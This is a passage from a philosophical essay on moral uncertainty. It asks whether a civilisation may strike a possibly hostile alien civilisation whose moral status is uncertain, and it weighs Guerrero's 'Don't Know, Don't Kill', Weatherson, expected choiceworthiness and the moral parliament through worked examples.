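The objection that a strike would violate rights assumes that the strangers have rights, and a decider may doubt that. The strangers might be machines with no feelings, or creatures whose minds are so unlike ours that we cannot tell whether anything is good or bad for them. Even if we knew every fact about them, we might not know whether they matter morally, because we might not know which moral view is right. This is called *moral uncertainty*.

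If we don't know whether strangers matter morally, a strike may exterminate a people who matter as much as we do, which would be a wrong of the gravest kind. It may also destroy nothing of value, which seems to make the strike easier to justify. But someone who asks "why take a risk?" about the strangers' weapons should also consider the risk of committing that wrong.

### Don't know, don't kill

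In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) defends a principle of caution: if you know that you don't know whether a living organism has significant moral status, you are to blame for killing it unless you believe that something morally substantial compels you to.

In Guerrero's main example, Douglas wonders whether it would be wrong to kill a pig for dinner, thinks hard about it and cannot decide. He has other food that he would enjoy, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame even if pigs turn out not to matter, just as a reckless driver is to blame even if the road happens to be empty. Guerrero also considers it reckless to kill alien life before investigating it, and imagines extraterrestrials who cannot tell whether we matter, perhaps because we seem to them as pigs seem to us. We would want them to follow the principle, which is a reason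 to follow it ourselves. A broader version, "Don't Know, Don't Destroy", covers anything that might have moral value, so it would protect a civilisation of machines.

A defender of striking will appeal to the exception, since our survival is surely morally substantial. Guerrero accepts that if you must kill either a human infant or an organism of unknown status, you should kill the organism. Striking a stranger that would otherwise certainly destroy us would be a similar case. But a one-in-a-billion danger hardly compels anyone to kill, especially if they could hide or keep watch instead.

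Guerrero excuses people who wrongly but reasonably believe that they have to kill, though the more serious the act, the more they must do to find out whether it is wrong. You need not check whether anyone lives in an abandoned house before inviting the neighbourhood to a party, but you must check before demolishing the house. By that standard, a civilisation about to sterilise a planet has a very demanding duty to investigate first.

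It is less clear how much doubt the principle requires. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that trees don't matter still doesn't know it, and would apparently be to blame for having one cut down to make a table. Guerrero considers limiting the principle to people who are less than about 80 per cent sure. That limit may be sensible for trees, but it would exempt a decider who saw a 10 per cent chance that a strike would exterminate a people who matter.

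### Is moral doubt like factual doubt?

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral doubt should guide us as factual doubt does. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle of syrup. She is fairly sure, but not certain, that she threw out a similar bottle of arsenic. Using the syrup would clearly be wrong. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is almost sure that it is permissible. Weatherson thinks that if Martha is right, she does nothing wrong by ordering steak, despite her remaining doubt.

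The argument is about Carla's and Martha's motives. Carla can leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. If the cow's interests really don't outweigh Martha's dinner, Martha need not care about them enough to refuse the steak, so her only motive for refusing would be a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson regards this as a kind of fetishism. Good people rescue a drowning child because the child needs help, not because rescuing children is right. By the same reasoning, if strangers really don't matter, someone who is almost sure that they don't can destroy them without doing wrong.

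In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply that a conscientious person can care both about other people's suffering and about whether she is acting wrongly. They describe someone who is sure it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to settle that before she could decide what to eat. Our doubts about an alien civilisation would probably mix these two kinds of doubt in the same way.

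Even if Weatherson is right, this helps little to justify an attack, because Weatherson agrees that factual doubt about the victim is morally relevant. If we believe that all beings with feelings matter, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the strangers have feelings, attacking them is as reckless as using the syrup. Weatherson also concedes that Guerrero's argument may work if it is about the risk of showing a particular vice, such as cowardice.

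A sincere mistake does not excuse the attacker either. Weatherson thinks a father in the 1950s who saved for his son's education but not his daughter's should feel guilty once he sees his error, however common his attitude was. Harman (2015) agrees with Weatherson in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, arguing that moral risk doesn't matter because, if it did, people who sincerely held a false moral view would have an excuse. So if the strangers do matter, an attacker who was 98 per cent sure that they didn't has still exterminated a people and cannot use that doubt as an excuse.

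### How much doubt is enough?

MacAskill and colleagues recommend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons that view gives for choosing it. We average this across moral views, weighting each view by our *credence* in it (how confident we are that it is true), and choose the option with the highest average.

In one of their examples, a doctor has a single vial of medicine for two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would leave the human with a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee with 100, while splitting it equally would leave each with 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient has an average value of 50, while splitting it has an average value of 73.5. The doctor should therefore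 split it, although this is slightly wrong on both views.

To apply the method to a strike, let *c* now be our credence that the stranger's existence matters as much as ours, and 1 − *c* our credence that it does not matter at all. We assume that the strike always works and has no other downsides.

| | Stranger matters equally (*c*) | Stranger does not matter (1 − *c*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
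| Strike | 100 | 0 | 100 × *c* |
| Leave alone | 100 × *p* | 100 × *p* | 100 × *p* |

Striking therefore has the lower expected loss only if *p* exceeds *c*. This rule has the same form as the break-even rule for a known weight *w*, but it applies even when we think the true weight is most likely zero. Suppose *p* is 1 per cent and we are 98 per cent sure that strangers are worthless, so *c* is 2 per cent. Striking then has an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for leaving the stranger alone, so we should still spare the stranger.

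We would have to be more than 99.9999999 per cent sure in the case of the one-in-a-billion stranger. Such confidence seems hard to justify. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong 13 per cent of the time. We can't score moral opinions this way, but we have no obvious reason to think we are better calibrated about ethics.

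We may also give some credence to views between the two extremes. Suppose we have 50 per cent credence that the stranger counts for nothing, 30 per cent that it counts a tenth as much as we do, and 20 per cent that it counts equally. Its average weight is then 0.23, so a strike is worthwhile only if *p* is above 23 per cent.

Greater caution does not strengthen the case for attacking here. In the table, each act leads to either a loss of 100 or no loss, and the acts differ only in the probability of that loss. A risk-averse decider should therefore also strike only if *p* exceeds *c*. The same is true of a risk minimiser who counts it as a catastrophe when any civilisation that matters as much as ours is destroyed.

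### Comparing stakes across moral views

The calculation treats a loss of 100 on one moral view as equal to a loss of 100 on another, but moral views do not come with a common unit. Suppose that, on the view that strangers matter, losing either civilisation is *s* times as bad as losing ours is on the view that only we matter. A strike then pays if *p* is above

*sc*/(*sc* + 1 − *c*).

When *c* is 2 per cent, this threshold is 0.2 per cent if *s* is 0.1, 2 per cent if *s* is 1, and 17 per cent if *s* is 10. A 1 per cent threat could therefore justify a strike if the stakes on the view that strangers matter were low enough.

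MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons are meaningful. They treat each possible scale as a separate moral view and ask which one our reasons support. If we began to take strangers seriously because favouring people we are related to seemed arbitrary, it is natural to raise strangers to the level we had given our own people, so *s* is 1. If the simplicity of treating everyone alike attracted us, we might instead lower our own people towards the level of strangers, which makes *s* smaller.

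When two views really are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues rescale them so that their values vary equally. If we did this using only the two options in the table, the stakes would be the same on both views, and we would follow whichever we found more credible, so at *c* = 2 per cent we would strike. But if we rescale over a wide range of choices, including ones where our extinction is certain, a 1 per cent threat still matters little on the view that only we count, while destroying the stranger matters a great deal on the other view. A small credence in that other view can therefore still be enough to spare the stranger.

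### When a tiny credence decides everything

On an absolutist view, it may be infinitely wrong to destroy an innocent people. Even if our credence in that view is one in a trillion, the expected value of a strike is infinitely negative, so we could not strike even if the stranger were certain to destroy us and four other civilisations. Risk minimisation has the same fault, since it also lets one consideration override all the others, however unlikely it is to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among the things expected utility may struggle to accommodate.

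We should presumably also have some tiny credence that it is infinitely wrong to leave our own people undefended. We can then no longer use the averages to decide which act is better, as happened when we treated extinction as an infinite loss. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their method fails here. Nobody has yet found the best solution to the same problem for factual uncertainty, but they expect it to work for moral uncertainty too. They also suggest that absolutist views may only rank acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another. We could then combine these views with others by a voting rule, which would stop a view with a tiny credence from outweighing the rest.

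The problem also arises when the stakes are finite. If we had a one-in-a-million credence that each bacterium matters as much as a person, the expected harm of killing a billion bacteria would equal that of killing a thousand people. Since an infection can involve billions of bacteria, we would have to give up antibiotics. Guerrero regards that sort of conclusion as misguided, which suggests that we need some freedom to discount extremely small credences. That would weaken the case for sparing a planet of microbes, but not the case for sparing a technological civilisation, unless we were extremely confident that such beings don't matter.

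### Views that favour a strike

Arguments from moral risk usually work best when one option is clearly safe. According to Moller in *‘Moral risks’ and those annoying reasonable doubts*, the general idea has roots in Catholic tradition. The Uehiro Centre's *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) applies it to killing animals for food, which risks a major wrong "without any correspondingly great potential moral upside". Martha could order tofu without moral worry. But a government that spares a hostile stranger may fail everyone it has a duty to protect, so peace is not morally safe in the same way. We therefore have to compare *p* with *c*, not just point out that a strike might be wrong.

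Even eating meat may not be so one-sided. MacAskill and colleagues note that some views count it as good to bring animals with happy lives into existence, as some farming does. Likewise, on a few views, destroying the stranger would be good even if it were harmless. A negative utilitarian, for example, might welcome the end of all suffering on its planet. If our credence that destroying the stranger would be a gain of 100 is 1.5 per cent, and *c* is 2 per cent, the two nearly cancel out. The threshold for striking then drops to about 0.5 per cent, so a 1 per cent threat is enough to justify a strike.

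Partiality also lowers the threshold, though by less. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should give our family and friends some extra weight even if we are fairly confident that everyone matters equally, because it is much more plausible that they matter more to us than that they matter less. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure that the stranger counts equally and otherwise think it counts a tenth as much. Its average weight is then 0.91, so a strike that is certain to succeed and has no other downside is worthwhile if *p* is above 91 per cent. If the stranger's weight were exactly equal to ours, no value of *p* would be high enough.

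### My favourite theory and the moral parliament

We could avoid comparing stakes by acting on the moral view in which we have the highest credence, a rule called *my favourite theory*. At *c* = 2 per cent, that view is that strangers don't matter, so we would strike the one-in-a-billion stranger if we lost nothing by doing so. The rule doesn't account for how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

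If we follow our favourite theory, our choice can also depend on how we count theories. Suppose we have 40 per cent credence that strangers don't matter and 60 per cent that they matter equally, so we spare them. We then notice that the second view has two versions, which differ on an unrelated question, and we give each 30 per cent. Our favourite theory is now that strangers don't matter, so we strike, although we are still 60 per cent confident that they do. MacAskill and colleagues use a similar example against the rule. We could instead choose the act that is most likely to be right, which avoids this problem but still doesn't account for the stakes.

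The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different approach, the *parliamentary model*, in 2009. We imagine a parliament to which each moral view sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain over many issues before they vote, and we do what they would decide. At *c* = 2 per cent, two delegates in a hundred speak for the stranger. They could offer to support the majority on other issues in return for peace. With a 1 per cent threat, the majority might accept, because it would give up an expected value of only 1.

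| Method | *c* = 2%, *p* = 1% | *c* = 60%, *p* = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Leave alone | Strike |
| My favourite theory | Strike | Leave alone |
| Parliament | Probably leave alone, if the minority has enough to trade | Probably strike, if the minority has enough to trade |

In the second case, the majority loses 30 if we strike and the minority loses 70 if we don't, so the minority has more reason to make concessions. The parliament therefore responds to the stakes without letting an absolutist with one vote in a trillion dictate the result. It may also find a compromise, such as hiding and keeping watch, that gives the majority most of the safety it wants. But the outcome depends on the bargaining rules and on what else is on the agenda. If a strike is the only issue, the stranger's two delegates have nothing to trade, and the majority may outvote them.

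A decider may be unsure which method to use. Weatherson describes a case in which the option most likely to be permissible has the worst expected moral value, and the option with the best expected moral value is the least likely to be permissible. The person in the case chooses a third option, which neither method recommends. Weatherson concludes that every theory must at some point impose a standard that a sincere person might reject. This is a fair criticism of anyone who hopes for a method that suits every doubter, but it does not show that all methods are equally good, and one that recommends extermination for a one-in-a-billion gain in safety seems poor.

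### Finding out what the stranger is worth

Destroying the stranger would also destroy most of the evidence about whether it mattered. We might have learned whether its people suffer, love each other or have moral ideas of their own, and some of those ideas might have improved ours. Bostrom argued in 2013 that because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to find out and to act on what we learn.

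MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point with the doctor and the chimpanzee. Suppose the doctor could pay 5 dollars for a letter from her future self, explaining what she had learned about the value of animals after long reflection. It seems clear that she should buy the letter, because she doesn't know which patient should get the medicine. Yet on either moral view, she would do better to keep the 5 dollars and give all the medicine to the right patient.

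Moral learning can make waiting better than striking now, even when striking now is better than never striking. Suppose *p* is 3 per cent and *c* is 2 per cent. Striking now has an expected loss of 2, compared with 3 if we never strike. If we could first find out for certain whether the stranger mattered, we would spare it if it did and destroy it if it didn't, for an expected loss of 0.02 × 3, or 0.06. If a hostile stranger has a chance *d* of destroying us before we find out, the expected loss from waiting is 0.06 + 2.94 × *d*. Waiting is better than striking now as long as *d* is below about 66 per cent.

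This argument is weak if we are unlikely to learn anything. Telescopes may show us how the strangers behave, but philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes a life matter, and more time may not settle the question. The answer may also come too late if the strangers are quickly growing too strong to destroy.

We may also reach the wrong moral conclusion. MacAskill and colleagues warn that vested interests can bias moral beliefs, and a frightened civilisation has an obvious interest in deciding that its neighbours are worthless. Even an unbiased inquiry could favour a strike. If *p* is 1 per cent and *c* is 2 per cent, we would initially spare the stranger, but we would destroy it if we became convinced that it didn't matter.

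A defender of striking can also use Bostrom's argument, since we cannot learn anything about value if we are extinct, and Bostrom's own concern was to keep humanity alive. But the stranger may be able to study questions about value as well as we can, and it might continue the work if it survived us. A successful strike is certain to destroy one of the two civilisations that could do this work, while leaving the stranger alone leads to the loss of one with probability *p*. To prefer the strike for this reason, we would have to think we were much more likely than the stranger to find the right answers, and we could hardly know that about someone we had never met.
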